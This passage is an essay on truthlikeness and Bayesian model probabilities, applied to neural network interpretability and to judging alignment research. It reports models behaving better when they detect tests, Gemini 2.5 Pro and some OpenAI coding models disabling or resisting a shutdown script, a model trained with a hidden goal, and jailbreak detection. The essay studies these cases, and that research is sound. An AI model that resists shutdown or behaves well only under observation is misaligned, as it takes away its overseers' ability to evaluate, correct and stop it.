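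Vassend leaves the probability attached to the model and changes what it means. An apparently simpler option is to give the model a probability of 0 and assign a separate probability to the claim "this model is the best one available". Vassend rejects this because Bayes's theorem also requires the probability of the data under each hypothesis. The hypothesis that a coin lands heads 30% of the time gives heads a probability of 0.3. But the claim that 30% is the best available estimate gives heads no particular probability, since the best estimate may still be a bad one.

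In his view, the measure of closeness depends on the goal. Suppose meteorologists use straight lines to relate windspeed to pressure, although they know that the true relationship is a curve. Someone designing a building to withstand storms wants the line whose largest error is as small as possible. If the meteorologists already know that windspeed changes slowly with pressure, they can rule out some very steep lines in advance, because those lines can't be closest by this measure. But if they measured closeness by a line's smallest error, any line that crossed the true curve would be perfectly close, and they should give steep lines more probability because those are more likely to cross it. Two people with the same evidence but different measures of closeness could therefore be right to assign different probabilities.

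The second measure is strange, and Vassend suggests a reason to reject it. If the true curve were among the candidates, only it should count as closest, but under this measure every line that crosses the true curve would tie with it. So he doesn't accept every goal as a way of measuring closeness to the truth.

Bayesians usually keep goals out of probabilities, using probabilities for what people believe and utilities for what they want. Vassend thinks this separation fails for models known to be false, and he challenges those who disagree to explain why the ranking of the lines should be independent of our interests. A believer in truthlikeness could answer that we should first estimate how far each line is from the truth at each pressure, then ask the builder which errors matter. This is right in principle, but like Niiniluoto's estimated truthlikeness, it requires a probability for every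 possible true curve, and meteorologists consider only a few simple curves.

Jan Sprenger offers another reading, in which a model's probability is the probability that it would be true if one of the models under consideration were true. Vassend argues that the two readings amount to the same thing, because Sprenger's requires us to imagine the world most like ours in which windspeed and pressure really were related by a straight line, and which world that is depends on the features we care about. Niiniluoto, in *Vassend on Verisimilitude and Counterfactual Probabilities* (2021), calls Vassend's intuition about the two readings "basically correct" but says the technical details need correcting.

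On either reading, these probabilities can't measure progress by themselves. Even if a model is almost certainly the closest of three to the truth, all three may be terrible. The probabilities also change when more models are added. If a good line has probability 0.8 and statisticians add three near-copies of it, each of the four might get 0.2, although the first line is as close to the truth as before.

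### When updating favours the wrong model

Ordinary Bayesian updating may not find the model we want, even among those available. *A Verisimilitude Framework for Inductive Inference, With an Application to Phylogenetics* (Vassend, 2018) shows this for the builder. If measurements are assumed to scatter around each line in a bell-shaped curve with a fixed spread, then as data accumulate, updating favours the line with the smallest average squared error, which is usually not the line with the smallest maximum error.

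For instance, suppose storm strength x is spread evenly from 0 for the weakest storms to 1 for the strongest, and the true windspeed is 20 + 48x² metres per second. Updating favours the line 12 + 48x, which is wrong by 8 metres per second at both ends. The builder's line, 14 + 48x, has a larger average squared error but is never wrong by more than 6. In the strongest storms, where the true windspeed is 68 metres per second, the favoured line predicts 60 and the builder's line predicts 62.

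In general, updating favours the model with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. If the true probability of outcome x is q(x) and the model gives it p(x), the divergence is

Σ q(x) × ln[q(x) ÷ p(x)],

where we add up the terms for all possible outcomes and ln is the natural logarithm. It is 0 if the model gives every outcome its true probability, and larger the more the model underestimates outcomes that often happen.

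When we update by Bayes's theorem, each observation multiplies the odds of model A against model B by the probability A assigned to what happened, divided by the probability B assigned to it. Over many independent observations, the average logarithm of this ratio approaches B's divergence minus A's. So if A has the smaller divergence, the odds in its favour tend to grow exponentially, unless A started with a probability of 0.

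This average gives little weight to rare situations. Suppose 99% of a clinic's patients have a mild infection that gets worse in half of them, and 1% have a dangerous one that gets worse in nine out of ten. Two models predict the chance that a patient will get worse:

| | Mild infection (99%) | Dangerous infection (1%) | Divergence | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| truth | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
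| model A | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.018 | 0.8 |
| model B | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.086 | 0.2 |

Model A is wrong only about the dangerous infection, so its divergence is

0.01 × [0.9 × ln(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.9)] = 0.018.

Model B is wrong only about the mild one, so its divergence is

0.99 × [0.5 × ln(0.5/0.3) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.7)] = 0.086.

By this measure A is much closer to the truth. If the clinic starts with even odds, after 1,000 patients it will almost certainly have overwhelming evidence for A. But a doctor who relied on A would send home the patients in most danger. B is closer by the builder's standard, which is the size of the largest error. B also has the smaller divergence if the clinic uses a relevance weight like Romero's and counts errors about the dangerous infection at least five times as heavily as their frequency warrants.

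Someone who could see the first row of the table would take the first number from A and the second from B. Doctors can't see that row, and a model often can't be split up like this, because the same assumptions produce all of its predictions.

In his dissertation, Vassend required the measure of closeness to agree with ordinary updating, and he thought that the builder's measure did. His later calculation shows that it doesn't, and he now concludes instead that we should keep the measure that suits our goal and change how we count the evidence, so that with enough data the closest model by that measure is rated highest. This seems better for the builder, who has no reason to care about average squared error.

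*Justifying the Norms of Inductive Inference* (2019) discusses one such rule, which Bissiri and colleagues call general Bayesian updating. It multiplies a model's old probability by

e^(−c × L),

where L is the loss, a score for how badly the model did on the evidence, and c is a positive constant. The results are then rescaled to add up to 1. If L is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened, and c is 1, this is ordinary updating. The clinic could count each dangerous infection ten times in L, and with enough patients B would then win. The number ten would be the clinic's own judgement, like the health service's weight on a missed infection.

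### Degrees of truth

Vassend keeps probabilities but reinterprets them. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, proposed a more radical change in 2024. He thinks credences in true-or-false claims work well only in simple cases, where exactly one of the hypotheses we are considering is exactly true. In other cases, he would assign degrees of truth between 0 and 1 to models, by which he means structures, usually mathematical, that describe some part of the world.

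Ngo gives degrees of truth to whole models because rating single sentences causes problems. "The Earth is a sphere" is mostly true, and it is exactly true that every point on a sphere's surface is equally far from its centre. But the sentence that follows from these, "every point on the Earth's surface is equally far from its centre", sounds absurd because it means that there are no mountains. If we judge the spherical model as a whole, we can say that it is closer to the truth than a flat one, and that it is good for astronomy but terrible for deciding where to ski. Some models don't divide into meaningful sentences at all. A neural network, a computer model made of many simple connected units, may contain a lot of information about the world, but we learn nothing about any particular thing from knowing that one connection has a strength of 0.3.

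He also argues that Bayesians describe the easier part of science. They measure evidence in bits, each of which rules out half of the possibilities, so a thousand bits would be enough to pick out one theory from about 10³⁰¹ equally likely ones. Ngo says that if every physicist with a doctorate had contributed a single bit about how to combine quantum physics with general relativity, they would have solved the problem many times over. He is right that updating doesn't give physicists a way to think of a new theory, and evidence can't favour a theory that nobody has thought of. This holds even if, as a Bayesian can reply, physicists haven't found that much evidence.

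Ngo doesn't think usefulness is enough, because he wants to explain why a good theory can predict so many different things. Niiniluoto makes the same argument for truthlikeness. But Ngo admits he can't say what would make a claim 70% true rather than 80% true.

John Wentworth objects that degrees of truth discard the information we need. If someone says that a shop is 500 metres away and it is really 520, the useful number is the error of 20 metres. When people disagree about whether a house is "large", they usually have different standards in mind, and a truth value of 0.6 doesn't show which ones. Wentworth agrees that we should think in terms of large models, but says that Bayesians can already do this by interpreting each sentence within a model, including a model of what the speaker meant. He grants that Bayesian theory offers little guidance on how to build such models, but argues that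 it doesn't hinder building them.

Ngo had already conceded part of this, saying that putting vagueness, approximation and dependence on context on one scale might oversimplify, and that he wasn't recommending fuzzy logic, the existing logic of partial truth, wholesale. Wentworth seems right about individual claims. The distance from the Earth's centre to sea level varies by about 21 kilometres between the equator and the poles, or a third of one per cent. An astronomer can do more with this figure than with a truth value of 0.99. Ngo's case is stronger for whole theories, because ranking them overall means combining errors about many different quantities. The result could be recorded on his scale, though he doesn't say how to calculate it.

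Abram Demski defends fuzzy logic as a step in the right direction, though he agrees it isn't exactly correct. He thinks we could in principle rewrite any meaningful statement in a language that doesn't depend on context, and that we use the context-dependent version to communicate. This supports Wentworth's position about as much as Ngo's, because if rewriting can remove the context, then context is no reason to call a statement partly true. The case for degrees of truth then has to rest on whatever vagueness or error remains.

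### Wealth as a measure of truth

In 2026 Ngo proposed a way to get the missing numbers. He uses Garrabrant induction, or logical induction, a procedure named after the mathematician Scott Garrabrant for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved. Ngo had criticised it in 2024 for concentrating on credences, and he now thinks that the criticism was mistaken. The procedure works like a betting market:

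1. For each statement there is a ticket that pays 1 if someone eventually proves the statement. The ticket's price serves as the statement's probability.
2. The traders are computer programs. The procedure goes through all programs that run reasonably fast, adding them one after another and giving each some money to start with.
3. The traders buy tickets they consider too cheap and sell those they consider too expensive, which moves the prices.
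4. As proofs arrive, traders who bet well gain money. They can then place larger bets and have more influence on later prices.

Ngo suggests using the same procedure to predict observations of the world, and treating a trader's wealth as something like the degree of truth of its model. In some ways traders resemble scientific theories more than Bayesian hypotheses do. Most traders haven't yet entered the market, just as nobody has yet thought of most theories. A trader can bet on heredity without betting on the weather. Two traders that specialise in different subjects can both gain wealth, whereas only one Bayesian hypothesis can be true.

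In the clinic example, suppose models A and B each have a trader that follows the Kelly strategy, which maximises the expected logarithm of its wealth. If a ticket's price is p and the trader gives the event probability b, this strategy multiplies its wealth by b/p if the event happens and by (1 − b)/(1 − p) if it doesn't. At a price of 0.6, a trader that gives the event a probability of 0.9 gains 50% if it happens and loses three-quarters of its money if it doesn't.

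When both traders face the same prices, each outcome multiplies A's wealth relative to B's by the ratio of the probabilities they gave to that outcome, which is the same ratio Bayes's theorem uses. So if they bet on every patient, A ends up with nearly all the money, even though B is right about the dangerous infection. But if more than about 4.7% of the bets concern dangerous infections, B ends up with the money instead, although neither the models nor the infections have changed. Wealth therefore measures success on the questions traded, which someone has to choose.

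A trader's profit also depends on what the other traders believe. Suppose the market gives each of ten claims a probability of 0.9. A contrarian who thinks all ten are false buys one ticket against each claim, which costs 0.1 and pays 1 if that claim is false. If two claims are false, the contrarian doubles their money despite being wrong about the other eight. A trader who agreed with the market would have had no reason to bet and would have earned nothing. For the same reason, betting on a true theory stops being profitable once everyone believes it.

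A trader can even get rich without a model. If a ticket for "A or B" costs 0.5 and a ticket for A costs 0.6, a program can buy the first and sell the second. Whenever A is true, so is "A or B", so the program gains at least 0.1 without estimating the probability of either statement. Ngo expects the largest gains in the long run to go to traders whose models contain insights that the others lack. This is plausible for science, but he hasn't proved that the market would develop this way.

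Ngo himself points out that wealth, unlike truth, is something traders compete for. If a nearly true theory's wealth is split among a hundred slightly different versions, each version is still nearly true but has only a hundredth of the wealth. Vassend's probabilities have the same problem. We could add up the wealth of similar traders, but we would have to decide which traders are similar, and the groups would still compete with one another.

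Traders earn money only from new predictions, but scientists also give a theory some credit for explaining what they already knew. A trader who entered the market with general relativity in 1915 would have earned nothing for explaining Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had measured decades before. The trader would have had to wait for a new test, such as the 1919 observation of starlight bending near the sun. Ngo thinks old evidence should count for something, but less than a successful prediction, since someone may have designed the theory to fit it.

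Scientists also repair theories, and a theory with a single mistake can keep most of the credit for its earlier successes once someone has corrected the mistake. Ngo suggests letting traders give money to improved versions of themselves, or invest in one another. Their wealth would then depend on these gifts and investments as well as on their own predictions.

Ngo looks for a solution by asking what degrees of truth are for. One answer is that we should use them to decide how far to trust a model over habit, intuition and tradition. When even the best theory is poor, we do better to rely on practices that have worked before, but when a theory is very close to the truth, we can trust even its surprising conclusions. Two models can both deserve this kind of trust, so trusting one more no longer requires trusting the other less. But a doctor at the clinic should trust A about the mild infection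 and B about the dangerous one. To give each model a single degree of truth, Ngo would have to combine these decisions, which requires saying how much each one matters.

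## Explanations of neural networks: accurate or useful

AI researchers have to decide how far to trust explanations of the neural networks they build. Developers train a network by adjusting the strengths of its connections, often billions of them, until it gives good answers. Nobody writes the rules it follows, and the connection strengths don't show how it reaches its answers. This is a problem for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend and to check that they do, because a system might pass a test for the wrong reasons. Interpretability is the part of this research that studies how a network's internal workings produce its behaviour. Its researchers disagree about whether to judge an explanation by how accurately it describes the network or by what people can do with it.

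### Testing explanations by intervening

A mechanistic explanation is a claim that a network carries out a certain algorithm and that certain parts of the network carry out each step. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that recognises rectangles. Perhaps some parts detect edges, others detect right angles, and a final part checks that there are four of them.

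Observing a network can't confirm a claim about what one of its parts does, because the part may carry information that the network never uses. Researchers therefore change the part and check whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and someone claims that a certain group of neurons (the network's simple units) holds the sum of the first two. A researcher runs the network on 3, 4 and 9 and records the values of those neurons. She then runs it on 1, 2 and 5, but overwrites the same neurons with the recorded values. If the claim is right, the network should answer 3 + 4 + 5 = 12 instead of 8. The share of such swaps in which the network gives the predicted answer is called the interchange intervention accuracy, and a perfect explanation scores 1.

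A circuit is a small part of the network that supposedly produces some behaviour without the rest. To test this, researchers run the circuit alone and count how often its answer differs from the whole network's, which gives the circuit error.

A low circuit error can be misleading. Suppose that either of two components, P and Q, is enough for some behaviour. A circuit containing only P reproduces the behaviour perfectly, but anyone who relied on this explanation would wrongly expect the behaviour to stop when they removed P. Researchers therefore also want a circuit to be complete. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, define this with the difference

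|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|,

where C is the circuit, M is the whole network, K is any set of components in the circuit and F measures performance. A circuit is complete if the difference is small for every K. Without P, the circuit fails and the network still works, so the circuit is incomplete. It should also be minimal, with no component that never makes a difference. Researchers can't always find a circuit that is faithful, complete and minimal at once.

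### Sparse autoencoders against a simpler method

In large language models, which produce text, a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers look for better units. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a second network that rewrites the first one's activity as a sum of a few patterns from a long list:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ.

Here x is the list of neuron values at one point in the network, each d is a pattern, and nearly all the z's are 0. Researchers hope that each pattern represents one concept. They usually judge an SAE by how closely it reproduces x and how few patterns it needs, because nobody has a list of the right concepts to compare with.

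In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether these patterns help with a practical task, detecting prompts from users who want help with something harmful. They compared the patterns with a linear probe, which is a sum of the values in x, weighted to separate labelled examples of harmful and harmless prompts. The probe includes no account of how the network works. The team trained both types of detector on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 prompts of a different kind. The test set included new "jailbreaks", which are wordings meant to get round a model's safeguards, and new harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request for synonyms of words in a dangerous instruction.

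The probe did better than the SAE on the unfamiliar prompts. The team had expected the opposite, because a detector that uses a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to pick up accidental features of its training examples. Given a random harmful prompt and a random harmless one from the unfamiliar set, the probe scored the harmful one higher about 99.9% of the time. No single SAE pattern could fit the training examples. Combinations of about twenty patterns fitted them and worked on similar prompts, but did distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAE further on conversations closed only about half of the gap.

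This is clear evidence about usefulness but weaker evidence about accuracy. One reason for the gap is that SAEs lose information. A probe did worse on the SAE's reconstruction of x than on x itself, and the drop was more than twenty times as large on unfamiliar prompts as on familiar ones. But the team suggests that the network may have no simple concept of harmful intent, in which case even a perfect SAE would have lost to the probe. A more accurate description of the network would then have been less useful for this task.

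The SAE did help the researchers find a flaw in their data. One of the patterns that best separated the two kinds of prompt seemed to respond to question marks, which worked because only the harmless examples contained questions. The team removed such accidental differences before training the probe, so the probe's success was partly due to the SAE. However, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simpler methods could expose such flaws about as well. In their post about the study, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they warn that an SAE's reconstruction error may be a poor guide to its value on the tasks people care about. The post adds that SAEs repeatedly looked promising until the researchers tried hard to find a strong alternative.

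### Judging the work by tasks

Smith and colleagues' team decided to give SAE research a lower priority, and in late 2025 it drew a broader lesson in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team had spent much of 2024 on SAEs and had found designs with lower reconstruction error, but it couldn't tell how much the improvement mattered. An error of zero would be wonderful but seems unrealistic, and nobody knew how small the error had to be before an SAE became useful. The team learned more from trying to use the SAEs. This is its best argument, and it resembles Parker's case for judging models by their adequacy for a purpose.

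The team now recommends that researchers choose a "North Star", a goal that matters for safety, and a "proxy task", something measurable today that tracks progress towards it. It also recommends trying the simplest methods first. The team thinks even attempts to understand networks completely should be judged the same way, by "empirical payoffs on tasks, not approximation error".

Its main example comes from the AI company Anthropic. When Anthropic tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of bad behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. But the model had also become much better at detecting tests, so the good results might not hold outside them. Researchers compared the network's activity on a pair of contrasting prompts to get a direction v that represents "this is a test". They then subtracted a multiple of it from the activity while the model ran:

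new x = x − c × v.

With this change, the model behaved badly about 8% of the time. The researchers understood very little about what was happening inside the network, and SAEs did no better than the single pair of prompts. Google DeepMind notes that if v also contained something related to bad behaviour, subtracting v might have caused the bad behaviour instead of revealing it. The team doubts this, but to rule it out, researchers need to know what v represents, which is a question about accuracy.

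Researchers can sometimes explain a model's behaviour without looking inside the network. In another test, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down before it had finished a set of maths problems. The team read the reasoning the model wrote before acting and concluded that it was confused about which instruction took priority. Once the prompt stated that shutting down came first, the model always complied. Others later tried the same change on some of OpenAI's coding models, which still occasionally resisted, so the explanation doesn't cover every case.

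Proxy tasks can also test understanding. Researchers in one study trained a hidden goal into a model and asked colleagues who didn't know the goal to find it. Some solutions amounted to a clever search through the training data, which included documents that revealed the goal, so it was possible to succeed at the task without understanding the network. The team warns that this is a general danger. For example, a lie detector that only catches a model when it writes "I should lie now" could get a perfect score on a benchmark but miss every lie that matters.

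Critics think that the emphasis on tasks will also lead researchers to neglect important work. A comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* points out that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had devised them. The team accepts that the biggest discoveries may come from undirected curiosity, but thinks that too many interpretability researchers already work that way. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a forum post, argues that new methods are judged against simple ones, so only work that beats the simple methods on the task survives, whether or not it helps anyone understand the network.

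### The case for complete understanding

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao (2025) defends the aim that the DeepMind team gave up. Gao works on interpretability at OpenAI but wrote the post as a personal opinion. He compares the pragmatic approach to debugging a program by making it print messages, where each experiment yields a little information and the overall picture may be misleading. Understanding the mechanism is more like using a debugger, which lets a programmer watch the program run and notice wrong assumptions she didn't know she was making. Such understanding matters most when two hypotheses predict the same behaviour, such as when a model might be behaving well only to avoid detection.

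His stronger argument is that alignment researchers want methods that will keep working on systems very different from today's, and understanding why a method works gives them a better idea of which changes would break it. For example, subtracting v might do nothing in a later model that detects tests differently from Sonnet 4.5, and the researchers might mistake the resulting 0% for good behaviour.

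Gao agrees that a field needs ways to measure its progress, but thinks it can do so by testing how accurate its explanations are. For example, researchers can use their description of a pattern to predict when it will be active, replace the real values in the network with the predicted ones, and measure how much worse the network performs. A stricter test for circuits is causal scrubbing, in which researchers replace each value with one from another input, chosen so that the swap should make no difference if their explanation is right. Every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest tests that Gao and others can think of, so researchers make progress by passing gradually stricter tests.

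He thinks they have done so. In 2022 researchers studied how a small language model completes sentences like "After Anna and Tom sat down, Tom handed the menu to". The circuit they found contained more than two dozen attention heads, components that carry information from one word to another. Each head has 64 channels, so the circuit had over 1,500. For behaviours of roughly similar complexity, Gao's group has found circuits with about half a dozen channels and neurons, and these circuits passed a slightly stricter test. However, the group trained new models to have simple circuits, while the earlier researchers explained an existing model. Gao guesses that his group can extend the technique to existing models.

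Others doubt that anyone could understand a large network completely. The DeepMind team suspects that networks combine some clear structure, which explains most of their behaviour, with many messy rules of thumb that also affect performance. Its leader, Neel Nanda, now thinks the most ambitious version of the project is probably dead, according to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him. A reader commenting on Gao's post argues that a person can't hold all the detail in such a network, and can't answer even one question with certainty without ruling out hidden structure elsewhere. Stanford's *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* replies that networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, and biologists haven't given up. Researchers can indeed record every value in a network and repeat any run exactly,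 but this access doesn't show that networks are less complex, because people designed the training process and not the algorithm it produced.

Gao could also answer the pragmatists by pointing to the messy rules of thumb. An explanation that leaves out these rules could be like the clinic's model A, which was right about nearly all the patients but wrong about those in most danger. But that is a reason to want an accurate explanation of the dangerous cases, and perhaps not of the whole network.

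The SAE results don't settle the dispute. They show that researchers can reduce an SAE's error without making it more useful, but Google DeepMind itself says that SAEs leave out too much to count as reverse-engineering a network. So nobody has yet found out whether a nearly complete explanation of a large model would be useful. The pragmatists' advice seems better for choosing a method to use this year, while Gao has the better argument about what to do when a method works for unknown reasons.

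### When two explanations fit equally well

Gao's aim assumes that there is a single correct account of a network to find. Méloux and colleagues tested this assumption on networks so small that they could check every candidate explanation. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed "exclusive or", which means that its output is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs, A and B, is 1. An algorithm can do this in at least two ways, with different intermediate steps:

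| A, B | A or B | A and B | A but not B | B but not A | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

It can compute the first two columns and output 1 when the first is 1 and the second is 0. Or it can compute the other two and output 1 when either is 1.

Suppose a circuit has two neurons, each with the value 2A + B. This value is 0, 1, 2 or 3 depending on the inputs, so either neuron can stand for any of the four columns if we choose which values to read as 1. Both algorithms then fit everything the circuit does on its own, but an intervention can show that they aren't both right. If we run the network on 0, 0 but give the first neuron the value it has for 1, 1, the first algorithm predicts an output of 1 and the second predicts 0.

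Méloux and colleagues found that interventions don't always single out one explanation. Two candidate algorithms for the network that computed "exclusive or" both passed every intervention test perfectly, each in several places in the network. Many different circuits also reproduced the network's behaviour without error, and a single circuit had several valid interpretations. The problem may be less severe in other networks, because these had very few possible inputs. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe a similar case in which two teams studied the same algorithmic task and proposed contradictory mechanisms for it.

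Researchers have the complete truth about a small network at the lowest level, since they can list every connection and value. They still disagree about which simpler description to call the network's algorithm. This is much like Miller's problem with the weather, where the facts were fixed but people could choose which conditions to treat as basic.

A believer in truthlikeness could say that both explanations are true as far as they go, because the neurons behave as each algorithm predicts under these interventions. The two conflict only if someone adds that one of them is the algorithm the network really uses. This is a good answer if both algorithms predict the same results for every possible intervention. If they don't, the one that better predicts the results of new kinds of intervention, or what happens after further training, is closer to the truth about those questions. In both cases,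 researchers have to say what they want an explanation to predict before they can rank two that have passed the same tests.

Méloux and colleagues consider similar options. Researchers could give up the idea of a single explanation and accept any that lets them predict and control the network, or they could require explanations to meet stricter or more varied criteria.

### Rating explanations by several virtues

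Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose a list of such criteria, drawn partly from Kuhn. Their best example of why accuracy isn't enough is an explanation that lists every calculation the network performs on a given input. It is completely accurate and gives all the causes, but it is as complicated as the network and predicts nothing about other inputs.

They define most of their virtues mathematically. Accuracy is the probability that an explanation E gives to the data it was built to explain, and fruitfulness is the probability it gives to new data. "Co-explanation" measures how well E links observations together:

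log [P(x₁, x₂, … | E) ÷ (P(x₁ | E) × P(x₂ | E) × …)].

Suppose that on one explanation, two odd behaviours each have a probability of 0.5 and always occur together. If researchers observe both, the explanation scores log (0.5 ÷ 0.25), or about 0.69 with natural logarithms. An explanation that treats them as unrelated scores 0. An explanation is "hard to vary" if no small edit would increase

log (accuracy) − complexity,

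which has the same form as the Akaike criterion for statistical models. The authors consider simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary the most important virtues for choosing between valid explanations.

They then judge four methods by whether they reward these virtues:

| Method | Virtues it rewards | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| grouping similar inputs and describing a typical one | testable predictions, adjustable simplicity | gives no causes and may fail on unusual inputs |
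| sparse autoencoders | accuracy, simplicity, success on new data | researchers can often change or add patterns with little effect on the predictions |
| circuits | accuracy under intervention, causal detail | researchers study each circuit separately and have few general laws |
| compact proofs | accuracy, simplicity, precise predictions | nobody knows how to apply them to much larger models |

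These ratings are two researchers' judgements about methods, and they don't show that any particular explanation is good. How simple an explanation is also depends on how simplicity is measured. When researchers judged SAEs by the length of the description an SAE gives instead of the number of active patterns, they avoided some known problems, such as splitting one concept into many. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the definition of simplicity an open question, and they let researchers weigh the virtues differently for different uses.

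Ayonrinde and Jaburi define a virtue as a reliable sign that an explanation is true, which would make their framework a way of estimating truth, but their own example casts doubt on this. The full list of calculations for a single input is certainly true, so its complexity can't be a reason to doubt it. People want a simpler explanation because they can't do anything with this one. Dellsén could say that they want to know what the output depends on, which the list doesn't show. That accounts for fruitfulness, but a complete list for every possible input would show everything the output depends on and still be too long to use.

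Compact proofs are the most direct attempt to make an explanation's usefulness depend on its accuracy. Researchers use an explanation of a network to prove that the network is right at least a certain share of the time. Suppose a network has to pick the larger of two numbers from 0 to 99. Researchers could find its exact accuracy by running it on all 10,000 pairs, but they can't do this for a network with too many inputs to check. If they understand the mechanism well enough to prove that it always works when the numbers differ by at least 3, they can guarantee an accuracy of 95.1% without running those pairs. A better explanation that also covers differences of 2 raises the guarantee to 97.0%. According to Ayonrinde and Jaburi, Gross and colleagues showed in 2024 that more faithful explanations do lead to shorter proofs and tighter guarantees. Greater accuracy therefore makes an explanation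 more useful for these proofs, but researchers don't yet know how to get informative guarantees for much larger models.

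## Judging alignment research whose results cannot be checked directly

Interpretability researchers can at least test an explanation by intervening on the network it describes. Much other alignment research concerns AI systems that don't exist yet and may be more capable than the people who have to check them. The difficulty of checking this research depends on what it produces.

| Output | Example | Is there a truth it could be close to? | What it is useful for | Who can check it |
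|---|---|---|---|---|
| experimental finding | a model lies less often after a certain kind of training | yes, about the models tested | predicting and preventing failures | anyone who can repeat the experiment |
| method | the training itself | only for claims about what it does | making models safer | anyone with a good measure of lying |
| conceptual argument | acquiring resources would help an AI system achieve almost any goal | yes, if the terms are clear enough | deciding what to test and guard against | experts, by argument, until someone finds a test |
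| research programme | having AI systems debate each other so that weaker judges can spot errors | only for its assumptions and results | producing more of the other three | anyone for its past results, nobody yet for its future ones |

Truthlikeness suits experimental findings best. Suppose a team reports that training cut a model's rate of lying from 40% to 10%, but the real rate afterwards is 12%. The report is false but close to the truth, and another team can discover this by running more tests. The training method, like a method of choosing nature reserves, is neither true nor false, and people value it mainly for its practical results.

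### Numbers, experiments and arguments

In an essay on whether AI systems could take over alignment research, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. In "number go up" research, people judge results by a clear quantity, such as how accurately a model predicts internet text. Some alignment research is of this kind, such as work to reduce how often a model flatters its users or cheats on its tasks.

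The research Carlsmith calls "normal science" also relies on experiments, but people have to interpret them. They ask whether an experiment was well designed, what else could explain the result and what to try next. He puts a lot of alignment research in this group and thinks it is about as hard to evaluate as biology or physics, where scientists have a good record.

No experiment or proof can settle a claim in conceptual research, so people think, argue and form a view without ever learning whether it is right. His examples include early proposals for supervising AI systems through debate, and overall strategies for making advanced AI safe. He is most worried about this kind of research, because disagreements in philosophy and futurism tend to last. Alignment researchers also disagree about which existing work is good, so it isn't clear whose judgement should define expert quality.

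A commenter on the essay objects that ordinary science depends on conceptual work too. The commenter had looked up how long cells take to reabsorb certain neurotransmitters, the chemicals that carry signals between nerve cells, and found about 1 millisecond in some sources and about 10 in others. The commenter thinks the shorter figure measures how long the chemical takes to drift out of the gap between the cells. Repeating both experiments would produce the same two numbers, so someone has to realise that one experiment doesn't measure what its authors think it does.

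Carlsmith answers that he classifies research by the checks available, whatever kind of thinking went into it. Relativity was a huge conceptual advance, but physicists could check it with mathematics and predictions. Once someone suggests that the chemical drifts away, biologists can probably test this. The commenter replies that such checks only help with suggestions somebody has made. People can usually confirm a conceptual mistake that an AI reviewer points out in a paper, but they can't confirm that a paper has no mistakes when the reviewer finds none.

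The division still holds despite this objection, but it gives less reason to trust experimental work than it first seems to, because a measurement can be precise and repeatable and still answer the wrong question. Research can also move from one group to another. Researchers could once only argue about whether models might deceive their trainers, but they can now test some of these ideas on real models. So an argument may be close to the truth long before anyone can check it, as Wegener's hypothesis of continental drift was.

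### Today's models as stand-ins

One alignment researcher compares the field's task to curing a disease that hasn't appeared yet. Doctors could develop treatments for similar diseases, but they would have to argue that the new disease will respond the same way. Alignment researchers likewise use today's models as stand-ins for later ones.

Considering whether a method will still work on more capable models can reverse a ranking. Suppose method A cuts deception in current models by 80%, but has only a 30% chance of working equally well on much more capable ones. Method B cuts it by 50% and has a 70% chance. If a method that fails to carry over does nothing, the expected reduction in the later models is 24% for A and 35% for B, even though A does better on every test that anyone can run today. Those tests can measure the 80% and 50% reductions, but the 30% and 70% probabilities have to come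 partly from arguments about how future models will differ, so estimating them again requires judging conceptual research.

Measuring progress by closeness to the truth doesn't avoid the problem that some alignment results can't be checked directly. "Method A cuts deception by 80%" may be almost exactly true of current models and badly wrong about later ones. Researchers can estimate the claim's truthlikeness well for current models, which they can test, but much less well for the later models they care about.

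### Benchmarks that track general ability

Even on current models, a safety test may measure something other than safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined whether models that do well on safety benchmarks (standard sets of tests for comparing models) are simply the more capable ones.

They first collected models' scores on twelve tests of knowledge and reasoning and put them on a common scale. They then found the weighted sum of these scores on which the models differed most, and used it as a measure of general capability. For chat models, this single number accounted for about 71% of the variation in the twelve tests. Finally, they compared each model's rank on capability with its rank on a safety benchmark. If no models tie, the rank correlation is

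1 − 6 × Σd² ÷ [n(n² − 1)],

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. It is 1 if the two rankings are the same and −1 if one reverses the other. With five models, swapping the top two and the bottom two gives a correlation of 0.8.

Researchers treated MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena as tests of alignment with human preferences. MT-Bench, which uses a language model to grade conversations, had a correlation of 0.79 with capability. Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, had a correlation of 0.62. For comparison, the capability tests correlated with one another at about 0.68 on average. According to *The bitter lesson for AI safety research*, a post summarising the study, around half of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with capability.

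Ren and colleagues warn that a developer could train a larger model and present the result as progress on safety. This is a good reason to distrust a rising score as evidence of what safety researchers have achieved, though the score is still accurate if more capable models really do follow instructions better. Ren and colleagues want safety research to deliver improvements beyond those that ordinary development would have brought, which is close to Dellsén's test for promoting progress.

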